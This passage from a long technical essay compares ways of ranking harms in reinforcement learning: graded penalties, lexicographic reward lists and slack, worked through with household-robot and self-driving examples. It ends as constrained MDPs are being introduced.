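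They tested the method in three environments. The first was a small grid world, where they computed the optimal policies exactly. The second was a grid world in which the agent sees an image and collects coloured objects. They trained this agent with DQN, which uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action. The third was a physics simulation in which the agent senses its surroundings with something like a laser scanner and moves by applying a continuous force. They show the agent behaving as intended in all three. In the second environment, an agent with the task "not purple" goes out of its way to avoid purple objects. In the third, an agent heads for a blue sphere and steers around everything else.

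These results are example trajectories, and for the learned policies Leahy, Mann and Serlin picked the best of four training runs. They are good evidence that graded penalties can produce the right behaviour in a trained network, but weak evidence of how reliably they do so. Measuring reliability would require counting how often the agents entered each kind of region.

Training was also harder with the penalties. For the image-based grid world, Leahy, Mann and Serlin first taught the agent to reach objects without penalties, for up to two million steps, and then added them. In the physics simulation, this staged approach had no apparent advantage, so they used the penalties from the beginning. They also found that a multiplier smaller than the theoretical one is often enough and speeds up learning.

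Their main aim was to combine trained policies without further training, so that a user could ask for "a sphere" and "not purple" together. Under minimum violation, this works in general. Under prioritized safety, two policies that each avoid a different thing may take different routes, and the combined agent can then go back and forth forever. To rule this out, the designer has to train for each combination of forbidden regions in advance or store extra paths. The combinations often worked in practice without these measures, but a designer who thinks of a new severity class after training can't always add it to the existing policies.

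### Ranked rules for driving

The example needs a factor of 50 because a route can cross many bad regions. If the agent can break each rule only once, a factor slightly above 2 is enough. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (Veer, Leung and colleagues, 2022) uses such a factor to choose a path for a self-driving car. The planner searches for the path with the highest score rather than learning from rewards, but the score is a weighted sum of the same kind.

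The designer lists N rules in order of importance. A path that keeps more important rules must rank above one that keeps only less important ones, so with three rules there are eight possible ranks, from keeping all three to keeping none. A path that keeps only the first rule ranks above a path that keeps the second and third. Veer and colleagues wanted a reward that always agrees with this ranking, and they proved that the following one does:

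$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(a^{\,N-i+1}\,\mathrm{step}(\rho_i) + \frac{\rho_i}{N}\right), \qquad a > 2$$

Here ρ_i is the margin by which the path keeps rule i, and is negative if the path breaks it. The step function is 1 if the path keeps the rule and 0 if it doesn't. The first term is therefore a fixed bonus for keeping the rule, and each bonus is larger than the next one down by a factor of a. The second term breaks ties between paths that keep the same rules. The proof requires every ρ_i to lie between −a/2 and a/2.

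The proof compares two paths at the most important rule on which they differ. With a = 2.01, the value Veer and colleagues used, the bonuses for three rules are about 8.12, 4.04 and 2.01. A path that breaks the first rule can gain at most 4.04 + 2.01 = 6.05 from the other two rules and at most a = 2.01 from the tie-breaking term. The total, 8.06, is less than the 8.12 it lost. With a factor of exactly 2, the bonuses would be 8, 4 and 2, and the gains from the other rules and the tie-breaking term could equal the 8 it lost.

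For ordinary roads the list has six rules. The car must not collide with anything, cross a solid lane line or cross a dashed one, and it should line up with its lane and keep its speed between 2 and 15 metres per second. The bonus for avoiding a collision is about 66, far smaller than the penalties in the previous example. The designer doesn't have to tune any of the weights, because they follow from the order of the rules.

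The resulting choices look sensible in simulation. When a stationary car blocks the lane and there is no room to stop, the planner crosses the dashed line if there is a gap in the next lane. If another car occupies that lane, the planner crosses the solid line and passes on the shoulder. If the planner's car is going slowly enough to stop, it stops, breaking only the minimum-speed rule. Veer and colleagues used the same settings throughout, and producing a plan took about a tenth of a second on average. Checking every combination of N rules could require 2^N optimizations, while their method always needs two.

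There are two reasons to be careful with the proof. The planner uses a smooth approximation of the step function so that it can improve a path by small adjustments, but these may stop at a path that is better than similar paths and not the best overall. More importantly, Veer and colleagues assume that the planner has correct predictions of where the other cars will go, and they leave uncertainty about this to future work.

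### When the outcome is a matter of chance

That assumption matters, as an example with two rules shows. Suppose an agent earns a bonus of 2.01 squared, or about 4.04, for keeping the more important rule and 2.01 for keeping the lesser one. One plan is certain to break the lesser rule but keeps the more important one. A second plan keeps the lesser rule but has a 40% chance of breaking the more important one. If we ignore the tie-breaker, the first plan loses 2.01 and the second loses an average of 0.4 × 4.04 = 1.62, so an agent that maximizes expected reward chooses the second plan.

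It would keep doing so up to a risk of almost 50%. A car that used the six driving rules this way would accept a 49% chance of a collision to avoid crossing a solid line, and a 3% chance to avoid going slightly over the speed limit. I doubt any designer who put "no collision" at the top of the list would want that.

The detour-based penalties have the same weakness. With C_p = 50, a 1% chance of crossing the baby's mat carries an expected penalty of 2.5, while certainly crossing the varnish carries a penalty of 5. To avoid the varnish, the robot would accept any chance of crossing the mat below 2%. Any ratio between two penalties sets how many of the lesser harms the agent treats as equal to one of the worse, and when outcomes are uncertain, the agent can also accept a small probability of the worse harm to avoid the lesser one.

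The remedy is to make the factor large enough for the smallest probabilities that the agent can trade. Number the severity classes from 1, the mildest, to n, the worst. Let p_i be the penalty for class i, h_i the chance that a policy causes a harm of that class, and W the ordinary reward the policy earns on average. Without discounting, the policy's expected return is

$$J = W - \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i h_i .$$

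Suppose two deterministic policies are equally likely to cause each class of harm worse than k, but one is less likely to cause a harm of class k. Strict priority requires the agent to choose that policy, regardless of how the two compare on reward or milder harms.

1. The safer policy saves at least p_k δ_k in expected penalties, where δ_k is the probability gap for class k, the least by which their chances can differ.
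2. The safer policy may earn less ordinary reward. Call the largest possible difference ΔW.
3. It may also be more likely to cause every milder harm. A probability can't rise by more than 1, so this costs at most the sum of the milder penalties.

The agent is therefore sure to choose the safer policy if

$$p_k\,\delta_k > \Delta W + \sum_{j<k} p_j .$$

The designer starts with the mildest class and works upwards. If the ordinary return can vary by 10 and every probability gap is 0.01, the penalties must exceed the following values.

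| Severity class | Calculation | Penalty | Severity weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mildest) | 10 / 0.01 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 2 | (10 + 1,000) / 0.01 | 101,000 | 101 |
| 3 (worst) | (10 + 1,000 + 101,000) / 0.01 | 10,201,000 | 10,201 |

Each further class multiplies the penalty by 101, or in general by 1 + 1/δ. If every episode ends at the first harm, the policy can't cause two milder harms in one episode, so the third penalty falls slightly, to about 10.1 million. If the same harm can happen several times in an episode, the penalties have to be larger, because the penalties for milder harms can add up to more.

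The two earlier rules follow the same logic. For the driving rules, the smallest difference is one broken rule, and at most every lesser rule plus the tie-breaker can weigh against it. For the detours, the smallest difference is one region, and up to 50 regions of the next kind down can weigh against it. Chance makes the smallest difference much smaller, so the penalties have to be much further apart.

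Like the Minmax formula, this bound is sufficient but can be far higher than necessary. In the household example, the ordinary return varies by 0.9 and the gap for injuries is 0.1. With a vase penalty of 2.5, the bound for the injury penalty is (0.9 + 2.5)/0.1 = 34, although any injury penalty above 3.5 is enough. The bound allows for the more dangerous action being faster, but in this example it is slower.

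This gives defenders of weights an answer to the objection from continuity, which concerns a designer who refuses every gamble with injury. The robot chooses from a finite list of deterministic policies, not from every conceivable gamble. If the smallest difference between those policies is one injury in a hundred chores, a penalty large enough for that difference settles every choice between them. The designer's view of a one-in-a-trillion chance of injury therefore doesn't affect what this robot does. The reply covers only the choice of the best policy, since the same weights can put other policies, especially random mixtures, in the wrong order.

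### Why suitable weights always exist

The result is a special case of an older theorem from optimization. *Preemptive and nonpreemptive multi-objective programming* (Sherali and Soyster, 1983) studies problems whose objectives have a strict order of priority, which the field calls "preemptive". It shows that if such a problem is linear, there are always finite weights for which maximizing one weighted sum gives the same solutions as taking the objectives in order. A problem is linear if every objective and constraint is a sum of the unknown quantities, each multiplied by a fixed number.

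A decision process doesn't look linear at first. The chance of reaching a state ten steps from now is a product of ten probabilities, and the policy affects all of them. It becomes linear with a different choice of unknowns. Instead of the policy's probabilities, let x(s, a) be the expected number of times that the agent takes action a in state s, with later occasions discounted if the task has a discount factor. The only constraint, apart from the fact that these numbers can't be negative, is that the agent must leave each state as often as it arrives there:

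$$\sum_a x(s',a) = \mu(s') + \gamma\sum_{s,a} P(s'\mid s,a)\,x(s,a)$$

The left side counts the actions that the agent takes in state s′. On the right, μ(s′) is the chance of starting in s′, and the sum counts arrivals from other states. P is the fixed probability of moving from one state to another, so every term is either a fixed number or an unknown multiplied by a fixed number.

The objectives are linear too. To get the expected task reward, multiply each x(s, a) by the reward for that action and add up the results. To get the chance of an injury in a task that ends at the first harm, multiply each x(s, a) by the probability that the action leads straight to an injury, and add these up. (With a discount factor below 1, later injuries count for less in this sum, so it is a discounted chance.)

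The household robot's problem has two unknowns, x(A) and x(B), which must add up to 1 because the robot chooses once. Its chance of breaking a vase is 0.5 x(A), its chance of injuring someone is 0.1 x(B), and its ordinary reward is −0.9 x(B). The possible solutions form a line segment from "always take A" to "always take B", with the random mixtures in between.

In larger problems, the solutions form a many-sided shape whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. The shape has finitely many corners if there are finitely many states and actions, and it is bounded if the task uses discounting or every policy eventually ends the episode. Each objective therefore has a smallest non-zero difference between corners and a largest one, which is all the earlier derivation needs. *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026)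 uses a modern version of this argument in a proof about planning with uncertain transition probabilities. The coordinates of each corner are fractions with a common denominator, and the proof uses a limit on the size of that denominator, calculated from the problem's data. Two unequal fractions with limited denominators must differ by at least some minimum amount. That minimum can be used in place of a probability gap, and the designer of the problem can compute it without listing the corners.

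The same proof shows why checking the corners is enough. The best solutions for a single weighted sum are the best corners and all mixtures of them. This is also true when the objectives are ranked in strict order, because each objective in turn only narrows the set of remaining corners. So if the two methods have the same best corners, they also have the same best mixtures.

*Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* suggests that the weights don't have to change when the robot starts somewhere else.

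According to that 2025 paper on optimization, the usual weights depend on the constants on the right-hand side of the constraints. Its proof instead uses weights that depend only on the coefficients. In a decision process, those constants are the starting probabilities μ, so one set of weights can serve for every starting point, at least if the transition probabilities and rewards are fractions that the designer can scale up to whole numbers.

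The theorem doesn't extend to every problem. Suppose a robot arm can move at any speed v between 0 and 1, earns a reward of v, and has a chance v² of injuring someone. With a penalty p, its expected return is v − pv², which is highest at v = 1/(2p) when p is at least 0.5. A penalty of 100 reduces the speed to 0.005 and the chance of injury to 1 in 40,000. No finite penalty reduces either to zero, because the arm has infinitely many speeds available and there is no smallest difference in risk between them. If the controller can only set the speed in steps of 0.01, a penalty above 100 stops the arm completely.

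### Choosing weights without knowing the gap

Even with a proof that suitable weights exist, the designer still has to find their values. She seldom knows the probability gap, and an agent that is still learning doesn't know the transition probabilities either. Leahy, Mann and Serlin face the same problem with their multiplier, and suggest estimating it from experience, choosing a heuristic value or setting it very high. The last option is the safest in theory, but very large penalties can cause numerical problems in training.

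Some evidence suggests that smaller weights often work. *Exact Lexicographic Scheduling and Approximate Rescheduling* (2018) studies how to assign jobs to machines when the objectives are in strict order. The standard method weights the objectives by powers of a "sufficiently large" constant. The experiments used 2, the smallest whole number that could work, and produced a solution with the right priorities for every test problem that the solver finished in time. However, these scheduling problems involve no chance, so the result doesn't show that small weights would be enough for a robot that risks injuring someone one time in a hundred.

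Another approach is to settle for a weaker guarantee that needs no knowledge of the probabilities. Zhou, Sundara Raman and colleagues (2022), in *Tiered Reward*, sort states into tiers, from worst to best, and space the rewards using only the discount factor. In the simplest version, with obstacles, ordinary background states and goals, the rewards must satisfy

$$r_{obstacle} < \frac{r_{background}}{1-\gamma} < r_{goal}.$$

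The middle term is the total reward for wandering among background states forever. Reaching an obstacle must be worse than that, and reaching a goal must be better. With more tiers, all the rewards are zero or negative, and each is more than 1/(1 − γ) times as negative as the reward for the next better tier. That multiple is 10 when the discount factor γ is 0.9, and 100 when it is 0.99.

Zhou and colleagues prove that the optimal policy is then Pareto-optimal, which means that no other policy is at least as good in every respect and better in some. For three tiers, the comparison covers how likely the agent is to have reached a goal, and how likely it is to have hit an obstacle, by each moment in time. Putting the rewards in the right order isn't enough to guarantee this. The researchers drew 1,000 random sets of rewards for a small grid world, all ranking the goal above background states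 and background states above lava, and 90.5% of them led to a policy that was worse than some other policy in this sense.

Pareto-optimality is much weaker than strict priority, however. Zhou and colleagues deliberately leave open whether a 5% better chance of reaching the goal is worth an 8% higher chance of hitting an obstacle. Their rewards can therefore lead an agent to accept a serious, avoidable risk. For example, a discount factor of 0.9, a goal reward of 1, a background reward of −0.1 and an obstacle reward of −1.1 satisfy the condition, because −1.1 is less than −1. The agent chooses once between two actions.

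- The bold action leads to the goal with probability 0.9 and to the obstacle with probability 0.1. Its outcome is worth 0.9 − 0.11 = 0.79 on average.
- The cautious action leads to the goal with probability 0.5, and otherwise leaves the agent wandering safely forever. Its outcome is worth 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

Both actions are Pareto-optimal, since the bold one reaches the goal more often and the cautious one never hits the obstacle. The agent takes the bold action unless the designer lowers the obstacle reward below −9. If the bold action hit the obstacle only one time in a hundred and otherwise reached the goal, she would have to lower the reward below −99. The discount factor is the same in both cases, so she can't use a rule based on it alone to determine which of the two penalties she needs.

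## The case that strict priority needs more than one number

Any set of severity weights fixes an exchange rate between harms, so there is always some small chance of injuring a person that the robot would accept to save a vase. That choice may never come up in a particular house, but some designers would reject the exchange rate itself, because they want no chance of injury, however small, to be worth taking to save a vase. In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed that preferences like this can be represented by a list of numbers in order of importance.

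### Where continuity fails

Expected utility theory, which von Neumann and Morgenstern axiomatized in the 1940s, describes how a person chooses between lotteries. A lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome, so the designer can treat each of the robot's actions as one. The theory has four axioms.

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, she prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she ranks p at least as high as q, and q at least as high as r, she ranks p at least as high as r.
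- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of the two she prefers.
- Continuity: if she ranks p at least as high as q, and q at least as high as r, there is some probability α at which she is indifferent between q and a gamble that gives p with probability α and r otherwise.

If her preferences obey all four, each outcome can be assigned a single number, its utility, so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The converse is also true.

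Let p be a chore that the robot finishes quickly, q the same chore finished slowly, with a penalty of 1, and r a broken vase, with a penalty of 2.5. A gamble that gives p with probability α and r otherwise is as bad as q when α is 0.6, because a 40% chance of losing 2.5 is as bad as losing 1 for certain. Suppose instead that r is an injury that the designer considers infinitely bad. At any α below 1, even 0.999999, the gamble carries some chance of injury, so she prefers the slow chore. At α = 1 the gamble is certain to give the quick chore, so she prefers the gamble. Her preference flips without passing through indifference, which violates continuity. No finite penalty can reproduce this. If the injury's penalty were a billion, for example, a one-in-a-billion chance of it would be no worse than the slow chore.

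Her preferences can still obey the other three axioms. Hausner proved that anyone whose preferences obey those three chooses as if each outcome had a finite list of utilities. To choose between two lotteries, she compares the expected values of their first entries, moves to the second entries only if the first are equal, and so on down the list. This is called lexicographic order, because dictionaries order words the same way. Different lists can describe the same choices. For example, she could subtract another 1,000 for each injury from a lower entry without changing any of her choices, because that entry only matters between lotteries with the same chance of injury.

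### Two numbers for one kind of harm

Hausner's theorem leaves open how long the list has to be. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* gives a condition under which two numbers are enough. The condition, called Safety First, singles out one unsafe outcome and requires that any lottery with some chance of it is worse than every lottery with none. Continuity still holds among the safe outcomes. The utility of a lottery is then

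$$u = \big(-h,\; (1-h)\,v\big),$$

where h is the chance of the unsafe outcome and v is the expected utility if it doesn't happen. If the unsafe outcome is an injury, and a broken vase carries an ordinary penalty of 2.5, the household robot's action A has the utility (0, −1.25) and B has (−0.1, −0.9). The robot takes A because its chance of injury is lower. It would do so even if the vase carried a penalty of a million.

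For a sequence of events, the paper adds an axiom called memorylessness, which requires that past events don't affect how the designer ranks possible futures. Suppose an ordinary event e happens now and τ is whatever follows. The utility of the whole sequence is

$$u(e\cdot\tau) = \big(u_1(\tau),\;\; [1+u_1(\tau)]\,r(e) + \gamma(e)\,u_2(\tau)\big).$$

Here r(e) is the reward for the event and γ(e) is the discount on what follows. The term in square brackets is the chance that the rest of the episode is safe. An injury has utility (−1, 0) and ends the episode. Suppose the robot earns 3 now and then does a job that injures someone one time in ten and otherwise earns 5. Without discounting, the job has utility (−0.1, 4.5), and the whole sequence has utility (−0.1, 0.9 × 3 + 4.5) = (−0.1, 7.2). The second number is 90% of the 8 that the robot earns when nobody gets hurt.

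Rewards earned before an injury therefore don't affect utility. A robot that does an hour of useful work and then scalds someone gets the same utility as one that scalds someone immediately. The axioms also imply that the chance of injury isn't discounted, so an injury 100 steps away counts in full, whereas discounting would shrink a single penalty.

An ordinary MDP with discounting always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, depends only on the current state and is optimal from every starting state. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* proves that this remains true without continuity, for a finite MDP with a list of rewards in lexicographic order. The proof keeps only the actions in each state that are best for the top entry. In the smaller MDP that remains, every policy is equally good on that entry, so the next entry can be maximised like an ordinary reward. Repeating this for each entry leaves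 the optimal policies.

The theorem assumes a discount factor below 1 for every entry, so it doesn't strictly cover the Safety First model that motivates it, which has a factor of exactly 1 for the chance of injury. The gap looks easy to close, though. If the robot only picks actions that leave its lowest attainable chance of injury unchanged on average, its actual chance of injury can't be higher than that minimum, with or without discounting. So the first round of deletions still works, and the later rounds only require the reward to be discounted.

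### Adding a second severity class

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* works out the details for one unsafe outcome. The following version for two severity classes isn't in the paper, but it uses the same method. Suppose the designer ranks any chance of injury below every lottery without one, even if the alternative is certain to break a vase. Among lotteries that can't injure anyone, she ranks any chance of a broken vase below every lottery with none. An injury then has the utility (−1, 0, 0), a broken vase has (0, −1, 0), and an undamaged home has (0, 0, v). Action A comes to (0, −0.5, 0) and B to (−0.1, 0, −0.9), so the robot takes A. If either harm ends the episode, the formula for sequences becomes

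$$u(e\cdot\tau) = \big(u_1(\tau),\; u_2(\tau),\; [1+u_1(\tau)+u_2(\tau)]\,r(e)+\gamma(e)\,u_3(\tau)\big).$$

Each further severity class adds one more number to the list.

Ending the episode when a vase breaks can give the robot a reason to break one. If its next job is to carry a pan of boiling water, with a 1% chance of scalding someone, its best policy is to smash the vase first, because that ends the episode before it gets to the pan. Large enough weights on a single penalty would create the same incentive. The designer can avoid this by letting the chore continue after a vase breaks. Each broken vase then subtracts 1 from the middle number, scaled by the chance that no injury follows, just as the formula scales ordinary reward.

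### What one reward cannot rank

In the last section, finite weights were always enough to make an agent choose the right policy in a finite MDP. This is compatible with the claim that strict priority needs a list, because choosing the right policy is different from ranking all policies correctly, including the bad ones. A theorem in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) helps to show the difference. Skalse and Abate start with several separate rewards and a rule for ranking policies by their expected returns on each. They prove that a single reward can put all policies in the same order only if some weighted sum of the separate rewards does.

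As in the argument for finite weights, the proof describes a policy by the expected frequency of each action in each state. Every expected return is linear in these frequencies, including the return from the single reward. The ranking depends only on the separate returns, so two policies with the same separate returns must also have the same return from the single reward. Because all these returns are linear, the return from the single reward must be a weighted sum of the separate returns.

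Skalse and Abate apply this to lexicographic order and find that no single reward can reproduce it. The only exceptions are problems in which each reward gives every policy the same return, ranks all policies in the same order as another reward, or ranks them in exactly the reverse order.

The household robot is one of these exceptions. It has only two actions, so any change in how often it takes A reduces one harm and increases the other. Ranking policies by injuries therefore gives exactly the reverse of ranking them by broken vases, and a single reward can rank every mixture of the two actions correctly. A third action is enough to change this. Suppose the robot can also carry the vase to another room before it starts, ignoring how long each action takes.

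| Action | Chance of injury | Chance of a broken vase |
|---|---|---|
| A (work around the vase) | 0 | 0.5 |
| B (the risky method) | 0.1 | 0 |
| C (move the vase first) | 0 | 0.1 |

Under strict priority, C is best. Any graded penalty that is larger for an injury than for a broken vase also makes C best, so a severity weight of 1.01 would be enough.

Ranking all the policies is harder. Compare A with a policy that usually takes C but takes B with a small probability ε. Strict priority ranks A higher, because A never injures anyone. With a severity weight of w for injuries, the single reward ranks the mixture higher whenever

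$$\varepsilon < \frac{4}{w-1}.$$

At a weight of 1,001, the robot's reward favours the mixture if the mixture takes B in fewer than 4 chores out of 1,000. A weight of a million shrinks the range of errors but doesn't eliminate it. The existence proof relies on the probability gap between deterministic policies, but a complete ranking also includes random mixtures, whose probabilities can differ by arbitrarily small amounts.

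A more complicated formula wouldn't help. Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues note in *Lexicographic Descent* that no real-valued function represents lexicographic order on the plane. For each chance of injury between 0 and 0.1, the robot has many policies that differ in their chance of breaking the vase, so each chance of injury would need its own interval of values, and no two intervals could overlap. Each interval would then contain a different fraction, but there would be uncountably many intervals and there are only countably many fractions.

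Skalse and Abate think the complete ranking matters even if the robot needs only one good policy, because training seldom finds the best policy in a complex environment, and the reward then has to rank the imperfect policies that training does find. They add that any single deterministic policy is optimal under some reward, since the designer can give 0 for the actions she wants and −1 for all others. But she has to know the right policy already to do that.

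They are right about imperfect policies, but the resulting errors are limited in size. Suppose we ignore task reward and at most one vase can break. Then a severity weight of 1,000 can misrank two policies only if their chances of injury differ by less than 1 in 1,000. It will correctly rank a half-trained robot that injures someone in 3% of chores above one that does so in 5%. The errors matter only to a designer who cares about differences smaller than 1 in 1,000, and whether she should care is a moral question.

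I find the argument from changing environments stronger. A weight of 1,000 may be fine in one house, but in the next the only way to save a falling vase might carry a 1-in-2,000 chance of injury, and the robot would take that risk. Any finite weight would have this result in some possible house. A list of numbers needs no adjustment, because the priority doesn't depend on the probabilities. Skalse and Abate note that even approximating lexicographic order with weights requires some advance knowledge of the attainable returns. But *Beyond Scalar Rewards* accepts that a simpler scalar reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. So the case for a list depends largely on how much the designer knows about where the robot will work.

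Writing a priority into one number by hand can also reverse that priority. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a language model to produce scientific ideas, with a reward it calls lexicographic. A checklist has five primary items and four secondary ones, each worth one point. If an idea meets at least four primary items, its reward is its primary score alone. Otherwise, its reward is its score on all nine. An idea that meets three primary items and all four secondary ones therefore gets 7, more than the 5 given to an idea that meets all five primary items.

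### How agents learn from a list

A lexicographic agent can keep its rewards separate. *Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári, 1998) gave an early algorithm for learning from rewards in a fixed order, and *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) generalised it. Both build on Q-learning, a standard method in which the agent estimates Q(s, a), the return it can expect after taking action a in state s. The lexicographic version keeps a separate set of estimates for each reward. With injuries first, vases second and the task last, a step goes as follows.

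1. The robot looks up the estimated injury return of every available action. It discards any action that falls short of the best by more than a small tolerance τ.
2. From the actions that are left, it discards those that fall short of the best on vases by more than τ.
3. It does the same for the task, then picks at random from whatever remains. Occasionally it tries a random action instead, so that it keeps exploring.
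4. It observes the result and updates all three sets of estimates.

The update for reward i moves the old estimate part of the way towards

$$R_i + \gamma_i \max_{a' \in \Delta_i(s')} Q_i(s', a'),$$

where s′ is the next state and Δ_i(s′) is the set of actions there that pass the filters for all the more important rewards. Without this restriction, the robot would overestimate how much it can earn from the task, because its estimates would include future rewards that it could get only by endangering someone.

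Skalse and colleagues prove that the agent's behaviour converges to a lexicographically optimal policy if the states and actions are finite, the rewards are bounded, and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. The tolerance must also be above zero and smaller than the difference in value between any two actions in the same state. This last condition presumably means the smallest non-zero difference, and the proof appears to work with that reading. Taken literally, it would rule out ties, so the injury filter would always leave exactly one action, and the vase and the task would never affect the robot's choice.

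The probability gap also affects a designer who uses a list, though in a slightly different form. Instead of making the injury penalty large enough for the smallest difference in risk, as she would with weights, she has to make the tolerance small enough for it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that she generally can't know in advance how small that is. Setting the tolerance to zero, as in the 1998 algorithm, doesn't solve the problem, because random errors in learning will give two equally safe actions slightly different estimates, and the robot would discard one of them for no good reason. Skalse and colleagues suggest letting the tolerance shrink over time, more slowly than the estimates settle, which they expect to work but haven't proved.

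When the transition probabilities are known, a planner can calculate the values instead of learning them. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, introduced lexicographic value iteration, an algorithm that does this, and tested it on a driving problem in which the car can drive itself on some roads. Their model also allows the order of priorities to depend on the situation. The approach is still in use. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) solves for one objective at a time, considering only actions that were nearly optimal for all the earlier objectives. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) applies the filtering method to an agent that has to follow norms, with separate Q-values for norm violations, a lesser kind of non-compliance, and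 reward, in that order of priority.

Filtering requires a list of actions to check, which a robot arm with continuously variable speed doesn't have. For such cases, Skalse and colleagues adjust the policy directly. The agent first improves its injury return, then improves the next reward more slowly, under the constraint that the injury return must not drop by more than a small tolerance. The algorithm enforces this limit by adding the injury return to the objective, multiplied by a weight that rises whenever the limit is violated. At each moment the agent is therefore improving a weighted sum, as it would with a graded penalty, but the algorithm finds the weights during training and keeps changing them.

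Skalse and colleagues compared their agents with three algorithms that constrain risk, running each algorithm ten times in each of three environments. In a large grid world with unsafe squares, where one move in ten went in a random direction, their Q-learning agent was the safest but earned no reward. Their two policy-adjusting agents were about as safe as two of the constrained agents and earned the most reward. In a simulation of a busy road junction, every algorithm had about as many collisions as an agent that acts at random, but they all learned to reach the destination more often. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, which seems too generous when collisions have top priority. If a lexicographic agent can't tell which actions are dangerous, it treats them as equally safe and pursues the task. They also point out that their methods don't keep the agent safe while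 it is learning.

### Projecting out unsafe changes

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LPPG-RL*, criticise earlier methods for using thresholds that depend on the scale of the rewards and need repeated tuning. Their method instead restricts the direction in which training changes the policy. For each reward, the agent calculates a gradient, the direction in which a small change to its policy would increase that reward fastest. Of the changes that don't reduce any higher-priority reward, to a first approximation, it then makes the one closest to the lowest-priority reward's gradient. Suppose the policy has two adjustable settings, the gradient for avoiding injury is (1, 0) and the gradient for the task is (−1, 1). Following the task gradient would lower the first setting and make injuries more likely, so the agent removes that part and moves in the direction (0, 1).

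This rule worked poorly on its own because, early in training, the agent spent most of its time near low-priority goals and learned little about the dangers elsewhere. Qiu and colleagues therefore pick a random cut-off in the list for each update and ignore everything below it, so the agent sometimes trains on only the top priority.

In a simple navigation task, the agent's priorities were to stay on the map, then avoid an obstacle, then reach a goal. After a million training steps, the policy-adjusting method of Skalse and colleagues and another earlier method still sent the agent into the obstacle. The new method avoided it across ten runs, but scored 427 for reaching the goal, compared with 740 for the method of Skalse and colleagues.

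The second test was a simulated humanoid, which had to stay upright, move forward and save energy, in that order. Qiu and colleagues compared their agent with one trained on a weighted sum of the same rewards, using the standard weights. Their agent scored 108 for moving forward, against 62, and used less energy. But it scored lower on staying upright, its top priority, with 543 against 571. That difference is small compared with the variation between runs, but it is in the wrong direction for a method meant to put staying upright first. Qiu and colleagues attribute it to the random cut-offs, since the agent spends only part of its training on staying upright. A strict order in the objective therefore doesn't guarantee that a partly trained agent does best on its top priority.

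### When risks are never exactly equal

The most common objection to strict priority is that lower priorities almost never affect the robot's choice. The robot considers the vase only when two actions have exactly the same chance of injuring someone. Such ties do occur in simple environments, where many actions carry no risk to people. Gábor and colleagues recommend their approach mainly for problems with several optimal solutions, where another criterion can break the tie. In a real house, though, any two routes to the kitchen probably differ a little in how likely the robot is to bump into someone. If the chance of injury is 100 in a million on one route and 101 in a million on the other, the robot takes the first, even if it has to knock over every vase on the way.

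Wray and colleagues call a strict order too rigid because it rules out even a large saving in exchange for a minimal risk. They add slack, an amount by which the agent may fall short of the best attainable value on a high priority to do better on a lower one. With a slack of 10 in a million, the two routes count as equally safe and the robot takes the one with fewer vases. The tolerance in the learning algorithm works the same way, but the designer chooses slack deliberately and can make it much larger than the errors in the estimates.

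One problem with slack is that it applies to each decision, so the losses can add up. Skalse and colleagues prove that a slack of τ can lower the total return on the top priority by as much as τ/(1 − γ), which is 100τ at a discount factor of 0.99. An agent reaches this limit if it gives up τ at every step forever. If the top priority is to minimize the chance of injury, with no discounting, the limit is τ times the number of decisions. A robot with a slack of 1 in 10,000 could add 5 percentage points to its chance of injuring someone during a chore that takes 500 decisions.

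The guarantee also covers only the top two priorities. Suppose the designer adds scratched floors as a third severity class and sets the slack at 0.01. One action never injures anyone, breaks a vase 20% of the time and never scratches the floor. Another has an injury chance of 0.005, breaks a vase 15% of the time and always scratches the floor. The robot treats the two as tied on injuries and prefers the second because it breaks the vase less often, so it scratches the floor every time. Without slack, it would have taken the first action. Skalse and colleagues show that without further assumptions, an agent with slack can do arbitrarily badly on the third and lower priorities.

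Slack can also violate transitivity, which strict priority obeys. Take three actions and a slack of 0.01.

| Action | Chance of injury | Chance of a broken vase |
|---|---|---|
| D | 0 | 0.6 |
| E | 0.008 | 0.4 |
| F | 0.016 | 0.2 |

In pairwise comparisons, E beats D and F beats E, because the chances of injury in each pair differ by no more than the slack, and the choice then depends on the vase. But D beats F, because F's chance of injury exceeds D's by more than the slack. The learning algorithms avoid this cycle by comparing each action with the safest one available. When all three actions are available, the robot discards F and takes E. If D becomes unavailable, E is the safest, F is within the slack, and the robot takes F. Its choice between E and F therefore depends on whether D is available, even though it wouldn't have taken D.

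A designer who uses slack has to decide how much extra risk of injury is acceptable, which is the kind of judgement that strict priority was supposed to spare her. The trade-off is also odd, since the robot will accept extra risk to people within the slack for any improvement above its tolerance in the chance of saving a vase, but will not exceed the slack to save any number of vases. The slack alone does not determine how dangerous the robot will be, because it is measured from the lowest risk the robot can achieve. With a slack of 0.01 on a single decision, the chance of injury could be 1% if a harmless action is available, or 11% if the safest action injures someone one time in ten.

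## The case for a separate limit on each class of harm

Slack limits only the extra risk that the robot may accept. A designer could instead limit the total risk of each harm, for example to 5 injuries and 40 broken vases per 100 chores. The robot then earns as much reward as it can within those limits, and the designer never has to decide how many broken vases are as bad as one injury.

### Reward under a set of ceilings

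The usual model for this is the constrained MDP, which adds a separate cost signal for each class of harm to an ordinary MDP. Let W(π) be the expected task reward of a policy π, C_i(π) its expected total cost from class i, and κ_i the risk limit for that class. The agent's problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\; W(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C_i(\pi) \le \kappa_i \;\text{ for every class } i.$$

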